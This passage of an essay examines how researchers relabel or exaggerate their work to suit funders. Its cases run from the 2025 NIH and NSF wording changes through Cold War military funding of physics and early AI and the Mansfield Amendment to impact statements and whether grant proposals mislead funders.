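In 2025 the Trump administration set out to end federal support for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes and cancelled research on climate change. Many researchers changed how they described their work, some before anyone asked. A study that BMJ Group summarized in December 2025 found that the use of words such as "gender", "racism" and "disability" in the abstracts of newly awarded NIH grants fell by half between October and November 2024, the month of the presidential election. Their use recovered somewhat but was still 25% lower in June 2025 than in January 2024.

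From March 2025, if a project did not support DEI activities but its paperwork used DEI language, NIH instructed its officials to request a version without that language before releasing the money. Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, compared the public summaries of continuing awards before and after. Of 5,461 awards whose summaries had contained terms from a list that NIH later used for screening, 39.7% contained none a year later. In the previous year, only 4 of 5,242 had lost all such terms.

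By 2026 NIH was scanning documents with a text-analysis tool. In Government Executive's *'Highly problematic for a thousand reasons'* (2026), a programme director at the agency gave the example of a report that mentioned "diverse perspectives". Someone had to justify "diverse" in writing, or the researcher could change the phrase to "various perspectives". Staff never received the list of forbidden terms, so they compiled their own from words that had caused trouble.

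Some of the work clearly continued. Trent Ford, the state climatologist of Illinois, told Grist that proposals that obviously studied the effects of climate change got through "with no problem" as long as they left out the phrase. His team had promised in late 2024 to consult a diverse group of farmers. The National Science Foundation asked the team to say "all American farmers" instead and then approved the grant. Grist also counted 889 foundation grants that mentioned "climate change" in 2023 and 148 in 2025, while mentions of "extreme weather" rose. The foundation also approved fewer climate grants, which explains part of the fall.

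In an older case, the work mostly survived. In 2003 members of Congress attacked NIH grants for research on sexual behaviour, and NIH received a list of more than 250 grants. It reviewed them and cancelled none. Kempner surveyed the investigators for *The Chilling Effect* (2008) and found that most thought NIH had become less likely to fund such research, but only a third expected to suffer themselves. Many believed that careful wording would keep them funded. About half had removed "red flag" words from later applications, and 17% had dropped studies.

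The evidence from 2025 is more mixed. Xie and colleagues asked reviewers to compare the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had stopped naming the racial or ethnic group they studied. The reviewers judged that the edit had changed a stated aim, exposure, outcome or treatment concerning that group in 49 projects, and only the wording in 20. Clinical trial registrations, which NIH's review did not control, changed less. Among trials linked to awards that had dropped a population's name, 4.5% ended early, compared with 2.5% of trials linked to awards with unchanged summaries, a difference that could be due to chance. But 7 of 45 trials in the first group also stopped naming the population in their entry criteria, compared with 5 of 105 in the second. Xie and colleagues could follow the records only until September 2026, and they could not tell whether most of the research had changed along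 with its description.

*Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026), a study of 28,081 working papers by economists, suggests that some researchers did change their subject. After January 2025, the share of abstracts using officially disfavoured words about gender, race or the environment fell by about 2.5 percentage points at universities that depended heavily on federal money, compared with other American universities. About half of the fall came from papers whose main question was about one of those topics, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. Environmental papers looked more like relabelling, since the listed words became rarer but the topic did not. The overall decline persisted when Rohner and colleagues left out papers that acknowledged federal funding, so the pressure seems to have reached researchers with no federal grant to protect.

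Wording could not protect projects when the administration objected to the subject itself. Xie and colleagues found that 46.7% of awards that named sexual and gender minorities appeared at some point on a public list of terminated grants, compared with 4.8% of all awards. The difference remained large after they adjusted for the number of disfavoured terms in each summary. According to the same list, NIH may since have reinstated most of these grants, but lawsuits contributed to that.

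Labels can also put work at risk when priorities change again. A scientist at the Department of Agriculture told Grist about a project on growing plants without soil, which staff had labelled climate research to satisfy the Biden administration even though it had little to do with climate change. Under Trump, officials eliminated everything with the climate code, including this project. A group that relabels its work gives up some control over what happens to it, because the next funder may judge it by the label alone.

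Rewording also makes a proposal harder to judge on its merits. Jenna Norton, an NIH employee and critic of the policy, told R&D World that researchers who censor themselves do worse in peer review, and she advised them to write as they always had. Some groups changed their research as well as their wording. Deborah Bronk, who heads the Bigelow Laboratory for Ocean Sciences in Maine, said in The Maine Monitor's *Maine research groups rewrite grant proposals, shift priorities* that her laboratory could justify its work by climate change, fisheries, the economy or coastal resilience. Even with those options, the laboratory made "a strong pivot" towards applied and commercially relevant research.

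Relabelling therefore seems to protect work from a funder that objects to its wording, but much less from one that objects to the work itself. Even the first claim is uncertain, because many awards continued with their summaries unchanged, and rewording may not have saved the others. Two years is also too short to show how repeated relabelling affects a research programme. The long history of military funding is more useful for that question.

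### Poor work behind the same shield

The main weakness of the protective argument is that relabelling works equally well for good and bad research. It changes only the description the funder reads, and researchers can add the word "resilience" to a dull project as easily as to an excellent one. A group with weak results has at least as strong a motive to relabel, because it would find it harder to get money elsewhere. In the worked example, if Marta's present work is worth 0.5 instead of 1, she should switch as soon as the foundation has more than an 11% chance of being right, but relabelling would let her continue it anyway.

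Defenders of the gap can answer that science has other ways of catching poor work. Reviewers reject bad papers, and a group that publishes nothing will eventually struggle to win grants, however it describes its work. These checks catch unsound research, but they are less good at catching sound research on a question that no longer deserves the money, because journal reviewers judge whether a paper is correct and interesting to readers, not whether the grant could have done more good elsewhere.

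The gap between stated mission and practice also protects researchers from funders whose new priorities are right. Several of Coburn's interviewees mentioned malaria researchers whose institutions had moved them onto COVID. A malaria group that was good at relabelling might have called its existing work pandemic preparedness and carried on. That could have been the better choice, since malaria kills a great many people, but the group could have done the same even if COVID work had been more valuable.

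A group can avoid this problem only if it relabels when the funder is following a fashion and switches when the funder is right. Suppose, with the same invented figures, that the foundation is right about half of its changes. A group that always follows it produces 0.94 on average, and one that always relabels produces 1. One that could tell the two kinds of change apart would produce 1.25. Most of the possible gain comes from judging the funder's reasons correctly, which is hard for a group whose salaries depend on the answer.

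## What military funding did to physics and early AI

For about a decade after the Second World War, the US armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the country's nuclear weapons, paid for nearly all American academic research in physics. The military also paid for much of the early work on artificial intelligence. Researchers in both fields usually described their work as basic science, while officials described it as useful for defence. The arrangement lasted long enough to show how this difference in descriptions affects research.

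The best-known figures come from the historian Paul Forman's 1987 study, "Behind quantum electronics". Kaiser (2020) goes through them in a lecture. Funding for basic physics research in the United States grew by a factor of 25 in about fifteen years, starting just before the war. In 1949, defence-related agencies provided 96% of the money for such research at universities. Forman's count includes the Atomic Energy Commission, which was nominally civilian but ran the nuclear weapons complex. Congress created the National Science Foundation as a civilian funder in 1950, yet by 1954 the defence share had risen to 98%, leaving physicists who refused defence money with almost no other source of funding.

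### Whether the physicists were free

According to Wang, in *The politics of big science in the Cold War*, Forman held that physicists doing basic research with military money had only "the illusion of autonomy" and were "far more used by rather than using American society". Kaiser's lecture slides, *Cold War Classroom* (2020), also quote Forman's charge that physicists "pretended a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had". If Forman was right, this was a gap in content like Marta's, except that the physicists played down the uses of their work, whereas she exaggerates how useful hers is.

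Three years later the historian Daniel Kevles gave a very different account in *Cold war and hot physics*. He agrees that defence agencies were the main patrons of civilian science between 1945 and 1957, but points out that physics flourished and diversified under them. Particle physics, which had no obvious military use, grew alongside fields with plain military uses, such as microelectronics. In Wang's summary, Kevles thinks most physicists welcomed the change and were not at all unhappy about contributing to national security, especially after the Korean War began. Physicists also acknowledged this work to one another. Phelps and Pollard (1956), in *Physics, physicists, and security*, told readers of the profession's own magazine that a great part of American physics research was related to national security.

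Forman's evidence is mainly about who paid and what the patrons wanted, and Kevles's is mainly about which fields grew and how physicists felt. Neither is enough to show whether the physicists were free. People under an illusion of autonomy would also feel content, and a budget that grows 25-fold can enlarge every field while still shifting the whole towards weapons. But a patron's hope for a useful result does not by itself constrain anyone. To tell real from apparent autonomy, a historian would need to know whether physicists could get money for questions that did not interest the military. It would also help to compare their choices with those of physicists who had other patrons, and to see what happened to the work when the sponsor became stricter.

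Wang examined the dispute through the case of a two-mile electron accelerator at Stanford. In April 1957, physicists there asked the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Science Foundation to fund the machine, which they estimated would cost $78 million to build and $14 million a year to run. In the proposal, they gave little reason for the public to pay beyond the machine's unique value to high-energy physics. They would accept money from any of the three agencies but privately preferred the Navy's research office, because it tended to give universities more autonomy than the commission did.

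Officials gave the reasons that the physicists had left out. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, justified accelerators as a way to show that American science was superior. In 1959, after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, President Eisenhower asked Congress for $100 million for the Stanford machine to show that the country was determined to excel. This part of the record favours Kevles's account, because the physicists had described their work honestly and had no need to invent a use for it.

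The commission's reasons for this generosity fit his argument less well. According to Kaiser, a 1951 commission memo proposed building one accelerator for every five nuclear physicists eager to use one, because five physicists made an effective team. The commission was to keep building about two a year while the international situation stayed roughly the same. In 1948 it had overruled its scientific advisers, who thought one large accelerator was enough, and built two to avoid hurting physicists' morale. In 1953, 75% of the physicists who finished doctorates with its support took jobs with it. The commission could let physicists choose their experiments because much of what it wanted was a supply of physicists. They were free in their research, but Forman was still right that they were useful to their patron for other reasons.

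Kaiser criticizes Forman's analysis as "dollar determinism" because it doesn't explain how patronage could change physicists' ideas. Part of his own explanation is class size. Physics enrolments rose about twice as fast as those in all other fields combined, as the government paid to train more scientists. Kaiser compared graduate quantum mechanics courses from the mid-1950s and found that those averaging about 13 students spent 13% of their material on what the theory means, while those averaging 39 spent under 3%. In Western Europe, where enrolment pressure was low, textbooks kept their long sections on philosophy.

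Lecturers with small classes may already have preferred a different way of teaching, so the comparison does not prove crowding changed the teaching. But Kaiser found no link between how a department taught the subject and where its students went to work, which counts against the idea that lecturers were serving military employers. If he is right, the funding changed the questions physicists learned to ask without anyone intending it, and no description in a grant proposal could have protected them from that.

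### What happened when Congress asked for relevance

In November 1969 Congress barred the Defense Department from funding any research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation" (section 203 of *Public Law 91-121*, 1969). The section became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader. Mansfield wanted civilian agencies to take over funding university scientists, not to have those scientists do more military work. Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research* (1970) reported that, by his figures, the department was asking for $311 million for basic research of the kind universities do, compared with $277 million for the National Science Foundation. He hoped to cut the department's academic funding to a quarter of the foundation's by the middle of 1971.

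At first the Pentagon replied that most of its projects were already relevant and that it expected no new type of review. After Mansfield protested, it ordered project managers to write a statement connecting each project to a military function and to end any they could not connect. Donald MacArthur, a senior research official, told Physics Today that making the connection in one step was very difficult, "but I could show it in three steps".

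Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, to check the results. In *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (June 1970), GAO reported that the armed services and defence agencies had reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434, or 6.5%. Only about half of those had any money from the current year's budget, and together they accounted for $8.8 million out of $379 million. GAO warned that this understated the loss, since many projects had run for years and would probably have continued.

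Officials told GAO they could make nearly any project count as relevant with "the proper phrases". In the Navy and the Army, the sponsor's own staff did this relabelling. The Navy gave its reviewers a separate category for projects that failed the relevance test as described but would pass if someone revised the title or stated objectives. An Army research office in North Carolina had its scientific divisions rewrite their statements so that a layman could see the military purpose.

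Nobody had defined "a direct and apparent relationship," so officials reached opposite decisions on the same research. The Army's North Carolina office rejected 28 projects that were already receiving funding, and headquarters reinstated 14 of them. Of 200 Navy projects in general physics, reviewers rejected five at the first two levels of review and 47 at the final level. The Chief of Naval Research ended support for projects he considered several steps removed from the Navy's needs. An Air Force official restored 73 of 88 astronomy projects because he saw possible uses in communications and surveillance that reviewers from other fields had apparently missed.

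Some of the rejected projects show how much the military had been willing to fund. The Navy had paid for research on diet and tooth decay for 14 years, then dropped it on the grounds that most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. The Army had supported a mathematician's work on Riemann surfaces, a topic in pure mathematics, for 16 years. Five Army laboratories had accepted the project even though they said it had no direct application to their needs. Until 1969, these researchers had been free to pursue their work without anyone showing a convincing military use for it.

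Better phrasing did little to help once officials decided that a whole subject belonged elsewhere. The Air Force disqualified 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects, on which it had spent about $12 million, because it judged that they belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission and the space agency. Better phrasing also did little to help researchers who named sexual and gender minorities in their grants in 2025.

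It is unclear how much of this the amendment caused, because the department was also cutting its research budget by 13–15%. Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* quotes an Air Force assistant secretary saying that the questionable projects were worth far less than the cut he had to make anyway. His staff used the test mainly to decide what to cut. The following year, Congress relaxed the rule to require only that research have, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense, a potential relationship to a military function.

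### The same contracts described twice

At Stanford, critics of military research compared researchers' own descriptions of their defence-funded projects with short statements about the same projects that the Department of Defense's project monitors had filed in a central database. *Department of Defense R & D in the University* (Glantz and Albers, 1974) covers all 111 defence contracts that the university's faculty held on 9 February 1971, of which 96 were for research and 15 for development.

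One physicist studied amorphous semiconductors, whose atoms are disordered, under an Army contract. The Army stated that the work was connected to materials used in night-vision devices. The physicist objected that "absolutely no connection can be made" between the two. He later conceded that he could not completely rule out a contribution, but thought it no more likely than if a civilian agency had paid for the work. The Army office's chief scientist said that basic research is "in the eye of the beholder." He understood why the physicist felt misrepresented but thought he was wrong to deny any connection.

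The Navy paid for an accelerator at Stanford even though most of the physics done with it had no apparent military use. The Navy was interested in how the physicists cooled their equipment almost to absolute zero, because it hoped to use the same technique in compact radar and electronic warfare systems. The physicists could sincerely pursue their own questions while the Navy got the cooling research it was paying for.

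A Defense Department paper on the study agreed that the two sets of descriptions differed greatly. It explained that the department didn't ask faculty to state the military relevance of their work, so most of them left it out, and the monitors added it for internal screening. The researchers had therefore told the sponsor nothing false. The Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, said that the department might lose some of its best scientists if it required such statements.

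Glantz and Albers argue that the researchers were free individually but that the military still steered the research as a whole. The military received between four and ten proposals for each one it could fund. A proposal needed approval both from outside scientists, who judged its merit, and from a military laboratory, which judged whether it would help with the laboratory's own work. Suppose physicists submit 1,000 proposals on whatever interests them, 500 happen to suit a military need, and there is money for 200. If the military funds only proposals that suit it, all 200 winners will be working on military needs without having changed their proposals. Each could truthfully say that nobody had told him what to study, which would support Kevles, but the list of funded topics would support Forman.

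The military requirements were classified, which weakens this argument. Glantz and Albers could match most contracts to published research objectives, but they relied largely on officials to link those objectives to military operations. In 1971, those officials had good reason to insist that all the research they funded was relevant. Glantz and Albers also concluded that the Mansfield Amendment had not significantly changed the work at Stanford. But they looked at contracts still active more than a year after it passed, when the Defense Department could already have dropped some that failed the amendment's relevance test.

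### Freedom in the early AI laboratories

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the part of the Pentagon that funded much of early AI, disqualified none of its projects under the amendment. Its director told Congress that he had already reviewed them in 1967 and 1968 and redirected them towards defence where possible. But GAO questioned several behavioural science projects, including one to build computer tools for social scientists at a planned cost of nearly $9.6 million.

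Philip Agre took his doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist. According to Agre (1997), the military's basic research agencies supported the main AI laboratories for over twenty years with remarkably little detailed oversight. He credits this partly to broad research topics such as problem-solving, learning, vision and planning. A student working on planning felt free because almost any interesting question about purposeful behaviour counted as planning. Officials could use the same topic to explain to their superiors why the military needed the work, since armies also have to plan.

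This freedom extended to people who disliked the sponsor. The Hertz Foundation, which existed to support military research, paid for Agre's first five years of graduate school. Scientists from a nuclear weapons laboratory largely ran its fellowship programme. They made the fellows sit through lunchtime speeches by Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, but knowingly gave fellowships to several students who opposed militarism. Agre writes that if AI was a servant of the military, "it enjoyed a wildly indulgent master". He spent many months of his funded time reading philosophy and literary theory.

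This is good evidence that a broad label can coexist with real freedom, but weaker evidence that the label produced the freedom, because Agre also gives other reasons for it. The foundation's officers spoke openly of wanting a healthy national research base, which they understood broadly. MIT gave students it considered smart wide latitude to follow their own ideas. Researchers and sponsors also both saw the world as one large technical system, so they seldom had anything to hide from each other. Agre thinks it would be unfair to say that the founders of AI were conforming to the military's demands, but equally false to call the field intellectually independent.

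### How "planning" became hard to question

Agre thinks the broad vocabulary harmed the field itself. He calls its vagueness "not a matter of conscious deception" but "self-defeating", because AI researchers found it remarkably difficult to imagine alternatives to their own methods.

Agre's main example is the word "planning", which had two meanings. In a computer program, a plan was a list of symbols that the machine worked out in advance and then carried out much as it would run a program. When researchers described people, planning meant any behaviour with some order or purpose to it. They moved between the two meanings without noticing. Agre traces the habit to *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, a 1960 book by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. The three defined a plan as any hierarchical process that can control the order in which an organism performs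 a sequence of operations, but never gave "process" a technical definition. Sometimes they meant a simple feedback loop and sometimes a branching structure like the diagram of a sentence.

In their account, a person's morning consists of dressing, eating breakfast and answering letters, and each of these breaks down into smaller actions. A critic might object that people don't work out breakfast beforehand. They open the refrigerator, see that there are no eggs and make toast. The critic means that no list of steps existed before the person started. A researcher used to the broad meaning of "plan" thinks the critic is denying that breakfast has any order at all, which is absurd, and replies that the person must have had a more flexible plan. No description of breakfast could count against the theory, because the broad meaning covers all of them. Yet the program the researcher then writes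 still works out its steps in advance.

Agre had the same trouble. As a student he spent years looking for an original thesis topic, but every idea led him back to a few technical solutions that others had already explored. He broke this pattern by filling notebooks with detailed accounts of his daily routines, including how silverware kept slipping into the garbage disposal while he washed the dishes. In these episodes, he did not seem to be carrying out plans. By then, however, he found it almost impossible to explain his thinking to colleagues, except for a few friends who would listen to long explanations.

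The vagueness was also useful. Researchers could try a technique developed for storytelling programs on medical diagnosis, because both tasks counted as planning. Agre values this inventiveness and does not think a stricter vocabulary would simply have been better.

Agre's account is weaker evidence against decoupling than it might seem. He does not claim that researchers chose the word "planning" to please the military, or that they would have spoken more precisely with civilian money. The psychologists' book and the wish to build programs that worked across many tasks could explain the vagueness without any influence from funders. He is also one witness, writing years after he broke with the field. His testimony does show that sincere researchers can lose sight of a gap between a word and the work behind it, which is one way researchers come to misdescribe their field. The military's tolerance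 left Agre free to dissent, but it did not prevent this problem, because for years he lacked the concepts he needed to dissent.

### "Basic research" in recent military grant calls

The Defense Department still funds a good deal of academic AI research, and much of it is still labeled "basic". Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, examined how the department uses that label in its calls for proposals. They collected 9,292 of these calls from the US government's public grants database and kept only the PDFs, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023.

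They made the collection searchable, grouped calls with nearly identical titles to find programmes the department reissued from year to year, and used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 topics. The software helped them find material, but their findings rest on a close reading of selected calls. They say they meant to open lines of inquiry, and they did not try to measure how common each pattern was.

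They found that calls for basic research regularly steer applicants towards military uses. In the 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, the department invites "ambitious 'blue sky' research" and defines basic research as study without specific applications in mind. But it also requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs, and lists training students for the defence workforce among the programme's aims. In a call for research on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, the Army mentions that the results could help to aim artillery. Another call, for basic research on networks of battlefield devices, includes a route to further funding for applied work.

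Applicants who read such a call learn to think about the problem as the department does, because this improves their odds of winning. Widder and colleagues call the relationship mutual enlistment, since the department also writes the ideas researchers are excited about into later calls. Agre described a looser version, in which officials only had to find the topic relevant. In the recent calls, the department asks applicants to help establish that relevance.

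Widder and colleagues also argue on moral grounds that the word "basic" lets researchers think of their work as unconnected to war, and so avoid hard questions about what the military will do with their results. A 1970 report in Physics Today hinted at this when it described campus scientists' worries about the Mansfield Amendment. If they justified their projects as militarily relevant, they might have to explain to student protesters why they had accepted defence money for work they had always called pure. The Pentagon already knew what it was paying for, so the new statements would have been news only to people on campus.

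Researchers could answer that the label is often accurate. Someone who proves a theorem about lidar signals may help foresters as much as gunners, and can't control who reads the paper. Universities have also become quite open about their research's connection to defence. *How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense*, which Pyati wrote for the association of leading American research universities, presents decades of basic research as the foundation of the Pentagon's current technology priorities. The label can't hide much when universities advertise the work as a contribution to defence, although an individual researcher may still prefer not to think about it.

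The calls cannot show whether the researchers who took the money thought about it, or what they went on to do, since a call records what the department hoped to buy. A winner of the lidar grant might have spent three years improving artillery, or might have mentioned artillery once in the proposal and then mapped forests. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that studying the awards themselves would deepen their work.

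## Whether funders are misled

A research group misleads a funder when something it says or omits causes the funder to form a false belief and make a decision that depends on it. An exaggeration that nobody believes is insincere but not misleading. A false belief that made no difference to the award does not meet this definition either, though it may be a reason to distrust the applicant. Blame is a separate matter, since a researcher who sincerely overrates her project can mislead a funder without lying.

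Omissions are harder to judge than statements because no applicant can tell a funder everything. A reasonable rule is that silence misleads when the applicant knows that the funder is relying on a false assumption. By this rule, researchers mislead funders when they "double-dip", or take money from two funders for one project without telling them. The second funder believes that the project needs its money and would otherwise have spent it on something else. Conix, De Block and Vaesen (2021), in *Grant writing and grant peer review as questionable research practices*, cite an estimate that between 2007 and 2011 more than $20 million of US biomedical funding went to projects that already had a grant. The Flemish and Dutch research councils now ask many applicants whether they have submitted the same proposal elsewhere, so those applicants can hide another submission only by lying.

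### Motive, confidence, content and the type of grant

Marta's gap in content meets the test most easily. If she promised a tool while planning to study addition, and the foundation would not have paid for that, she misled it. If she changed her plan only after the award and still hasn't told the foundation when it decides whether to renew the grant, she misleads it at that point.

When Marta claims more confidence than she has, whether she misleads the foundation depends on how its reviewers interpret the claim. Suppose the foundation funds any project with at least a one in ten chance of helping auditors. Marta privately puts the chance at one in fifty but writes that the project "will" help. If the reviewers take this to mean about one in five, they fund a project they would have rejected had they known her estimate. If they have learned to ignore such claims and fund her because the experiments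 are good, her exaggeration doesn't affect their decision.

The type of grant largely determines whether a gap between stated and actual motives affects the decision. A restricted grant pays for a named project or purpose. The foundation has a written description of Marta's experiments, so it gets roughly what it paid for whether she is worried about deception or just curious about numbers. Her motive matters only when the plan has to change.

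An unrestricted grant lets a group decide how to spend the money. Marta could drop addition for another question without breaking a promise, so a gap in content is hard to create unless she leaves the mission. But the foundation is now relying on her judgement about what would best serve that mission. If she lets it think that auditors' needs guide her choices when curiosity does, it has a false belief about the judgement it is paying for. A donor who gives her unrestricted money because she is an excellent scientist has no such belief, so she can follow her curiosity without misleading anyone.

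### What academics admit about impact statements

The best-known evidence about gaps in confidence comes from impact statements, in which applicants predict how their research will benefit people outside universities. Research Councils UK, which then represented Britain's main public research funders, began requiring them in 2009, and the Australian Research Council has a similar rule. *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2016) reports what 50 academics said in interviews about writing these statements. They worked at two research-intensive universities, one in Britain and one in Australia, and came from the arts, humanities, social sciences and natural sciences. According to Times Higher Education, all had written impact statements and some had also reviewed them. Chubb's doctoral thesis on the same research, *Instrumentalism and epistemic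 responsibility* (2017), reports 30 participants in Britain and 21 in Australia, most of them well into their careers.

Many interviewees were blunt about their impact claims. A British professor said of one, "Would I believe it? No, would it help me get the money – yes." Another said, "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies." Interviewees called the predictions "charades" and "made up stories". The Conversation's *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research* reports that the pressure was greatest where a use was hard to see, as in theoretical physics or literary theory.

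Some of them justified this as a matter of survival. An Australian professor thought anyone too ethical to bend the rules would be in trouble with their head of department, and called this "deplorable". Others blamed the funders for asking a question no scientist could answer, since nobody knows at the outset where research will lead. An Australian lecturer denied there was anything to justify, because fitting research into a bigger picture "might require a bit of imagination, it's not telling lies".

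The second justification is weaker than it sounds, because the rules did not force British applicants to invent an impact. Chubb and Watermeyer's *Impact sensationalism* quotes the research councils' advice that applicants who saw no route to impact should use the statement to explain why. The councils expected this to be rare, however, and a cautious applicant might well have feared that such an explanation would hurt her chances.

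The lecturer's defence works for some statements. If someone writes that a theory of turbulence might one day help to design quieter aircraft, and she believes this is a realistic possibility, there is no gap between her stated mission and her practice. The professor who wouldn't have believed his own claim cannot use this defence.

It is much less clear whether the exaggerations affected any awards. The councils said that they judged proposals mainly on the quality of the research. Some of the academics interviewed said that impact did not decide how they assessed grants, while others said it did. The mathematician Mathews quotes a British professor whose proposals describe the real work in the middle but "on the fringes will tell some untruths about what it might do". A panel that reads only the middle funds the work it meant to fund, but one that uses the fringes to choose between two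 equally good proposals may choose the wrong one.

Interviews with fifty people at two universities cannot show how common any of this is. Times Higher Education reported that academics "routinely lie and exaggerate", and Chubb and Watermeyer later complained that sensationalist headlines had elaborated on their findings. Participants sometimes described what their colleagues did, and people complaining about bureaucracy may use the word "lie" loosely. Interviews with applicants cannot show what the funders believed. Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, replied that a small number of proposals went too far but most were accurate, and that expert reviewers have "a really good and sharp sense of what's plausible". He had a reputation to defend, but he had also seen far more proposals than the interviewees.

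A later survey gives a better idea of how often researchers exaggerate. Conix, De Peuter and colleagues (2023), in *Questionable research practices in competitive grant funding*, analysed 704 responses from applicants, reviewers and panel members of the Research Foundation – Flanders, a large Belgian funder. Respondents rated how often they had engaged in various practices in the past decade, from 1 (never) to 7 (almost always). About 75% of the applicants had at least sometimes overstated their confidence in a proposal's predictions, and 28% had done so regularly (a score of 4 or more).

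The respondents chose to take part, and most worked in Europe, so these percentages may not hold elsewhere. They may also be too low, since the questionnaire presented the practices as questionable and people tend to understate their own misconduct. The researchers expected people who engaged in more of the practices to report more success in winning grants, but found no link. That test combined exaggeration with different practices, such as careless reviewing, so it doesn't show whether exaggeration helps applicants win grants.

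### Whether the competition is to blame

In their 2021 article, Conix, De Block and Vaesen argue that the usual way of awarding grants leads researchers to break the rules of their profession. They compare five codes of conduct for scientists and reviewers and draw up a list of common values: accountability, honesty, impartiality, responsibility and fairness. They distinguish forces, which make questionable conduct a condition of applying, from incentives, which reward it but leave people free to refuse.

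Conix, De Block and Vaesen's main example of a practice that funding systems force on applicants is giving timelines, milestones and expected results. Scientists have badly misjudged the prospects of continental drift, of prions (the proteins behind mad cow disease) and of the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, so an applicant who has to list her results for the next four years is making claims she cannot justify. They count double-dipping, presenting finished work as a plan and grantsmanship among the practices that funding systems reward but do not force. Grantsmanship is the skill of making a proposal attractive in ways that have little to do with its scientific merit. Some universities encourage researchers to hire consultants for this, even though the consultants may know nothing about the subject. An applicant who wins this way takes money from someone who may have had a better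 project.

The forced predictions are probably the lesser problem for funders. A foundation that demands a four-year timetable from every applicant has little excuse for taking it literally, and an applicant who gives her best guess has hidden nothing. Tamarinde Haven, a research integrity scholar who reviewed the article, similarly thought that some of the practices were questionable only if applicants failed to disclose them, and that even double-dipping need not do harm if the funder knows about it. Conix and colleagues agreed that disclosure would help with some problems, but thought it would not help with many others.

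Haven also suggested that fierce competition caused most of the harm, and that people would be less tempted to cheat under the same system if more applicants succeeded. Conix and his co-authors accepted that grant competitions don't have to be so fierce, but replied that any competition leaves some incentive to cheat, and that the few who still failed might feel it more keenly and be more tempted. Neither side had evidence about what happens when success rates rise.

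Another objection is that the focus on misconduct distracts from the bigger problem of how funding shapes science. In *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, Meirmans (2024) analysed written comments from group sessions with 53 Dutch and Swiss researchers. She had introduced them to the standard list of questionable practices, but only about 9% of their 317 comments concerned these or outright misconduct. Most were about how funding makes science predictable, fashionable and short-sighted. She concludes that stricter rules for researchers might make matters worse.

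But her percentage understates how much dishonesty the researchers described, because she counted some of it under other headings, such as research planning and strategic applications. For example, a junior Dutch medical researcher wrote that people sometimes propose large projects to generate income and spend a small part of it on the basic research that really interests them. This could be a gap in content, depending on what the funder allows. A funder that pays for one project and gets another also has reason to complain, though Meirmans may be right that the effect on science is the greater harm.

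### The defence that everyone knows

Researchers often defend misleading proposals by saying that everyone knows how to read them. If so, the funder forms no false belief and is not misled. Many scientists say that applicants to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) propose work they have largely finished, which gives this defence some support.

Good Science Project's *Do We Fund New Research or Not?* (2024) describes how researchers get grants for work they have already done. A researcher runs a round of experiments and then proposes to do the ones that succeeded, presenting some of the results as "preliminary data" which suggest that the project will work. When the grant arrives, she reports that the project was a success and spends the money on new experiments, which become the basis of her next proposal. A university's vice president for research said that NIH "doesn't fund research,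 it REfunds research". One professor quotes a maxim that an NIH proposal needs three aims, two already finished and a third that the applicant will never attempt.

Officials seem to know that applicants propose work they have already partly done. An NIH leader told the Good Science Project that "we all know" applicants have already done two-thirds of the work when they apply. The agency's 1978 report on peer review noted that applicants had sometimes presented work that was partly or substantially complete as if it were still planned. In 1980 the physicist Richard Muller wrote in *Science* that nobody could expect a proposal to be funded until much of the work was done.

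A critic of the system gathered these testimonies, several of which are anonymous, and the fractions are rough impressions. But the testimonies come from people in different positions over more than forty years, and Meirmans's Dutch participants described the same practice. The practice is probably common, though nobody can say how common.

Suppose an experienced NIH official reads such a proposal. She assumes most of the experiments are finished, takes them as proof that the applicant is good, and expects the money to pay for something new. The applicant has not misled her. She is in effect funding the scientist rather than the project, which may be a sensible policy.

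It isn't the official policy, though. NIH states on its website that by law it cannot "pay for research that has already been done". Applicants can reply that the money goes to new experiments, but no panel has reviewed those experiments, while Congress and the public think that reviewers have approved them. An official who knows this can excuse the applicant for misinforming her, but not on behalf of the people whose money it is, and if she stays silent, she is helping to mislead them.

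The defence has another weakness even among insiders, who may know that applicants exaggerate without knowing how much each one does. Suppose Marta gives her project a one in fifty chance of helping auditors but writes that it "will" help, while a more careful colleague, whose project has a one in five chance, writes that it "may" help. A reviewer who discounts all such claims by the same amount still ranks Marta first. That discount would work only if everyone exaggerated equally, but in the Flemish survey over a quarter of applicants regularly overstated their confidence, while about a quarter did not report doing so at all.

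### People who don't share the convention

New donors are the funders most obviously unfamiliar with the convention. Someone who made a fortune in software and has just started a foundation may read a research proposal as she would a business contract. Nobody has told her that two of the three aims may already be finished, or that "will" can mean "could conceivably". She may learn this after a few rounds of grants, but by then she will have made decisions based on what she read.

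The public is in a similar position and has fewer chances to learn that impact claims are exaggerated. Times Higher Education called such exaggeration "an open secret in academia", but the wide coverage of Chubb and Watermeyer's interviews suggests that it was not well known outside it. Taxpayers never see the original claims, so they cannot discount them, and governments may repeat the claims to them to justify the research budget.

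Honest applicants may know the convention and still lose from it. A reviewer who expects exaggeration will read a modest claim as a sign of a weak project. Conix, De Block and Vaesen argue that tolerating these practices is therefore unfair to researchers who refuse to join in. The defence that everyone knows about the convention doesn't help these researchers, because a reviewer cannot tell a modest claim about a strong project from an inflated claim about a weak one.

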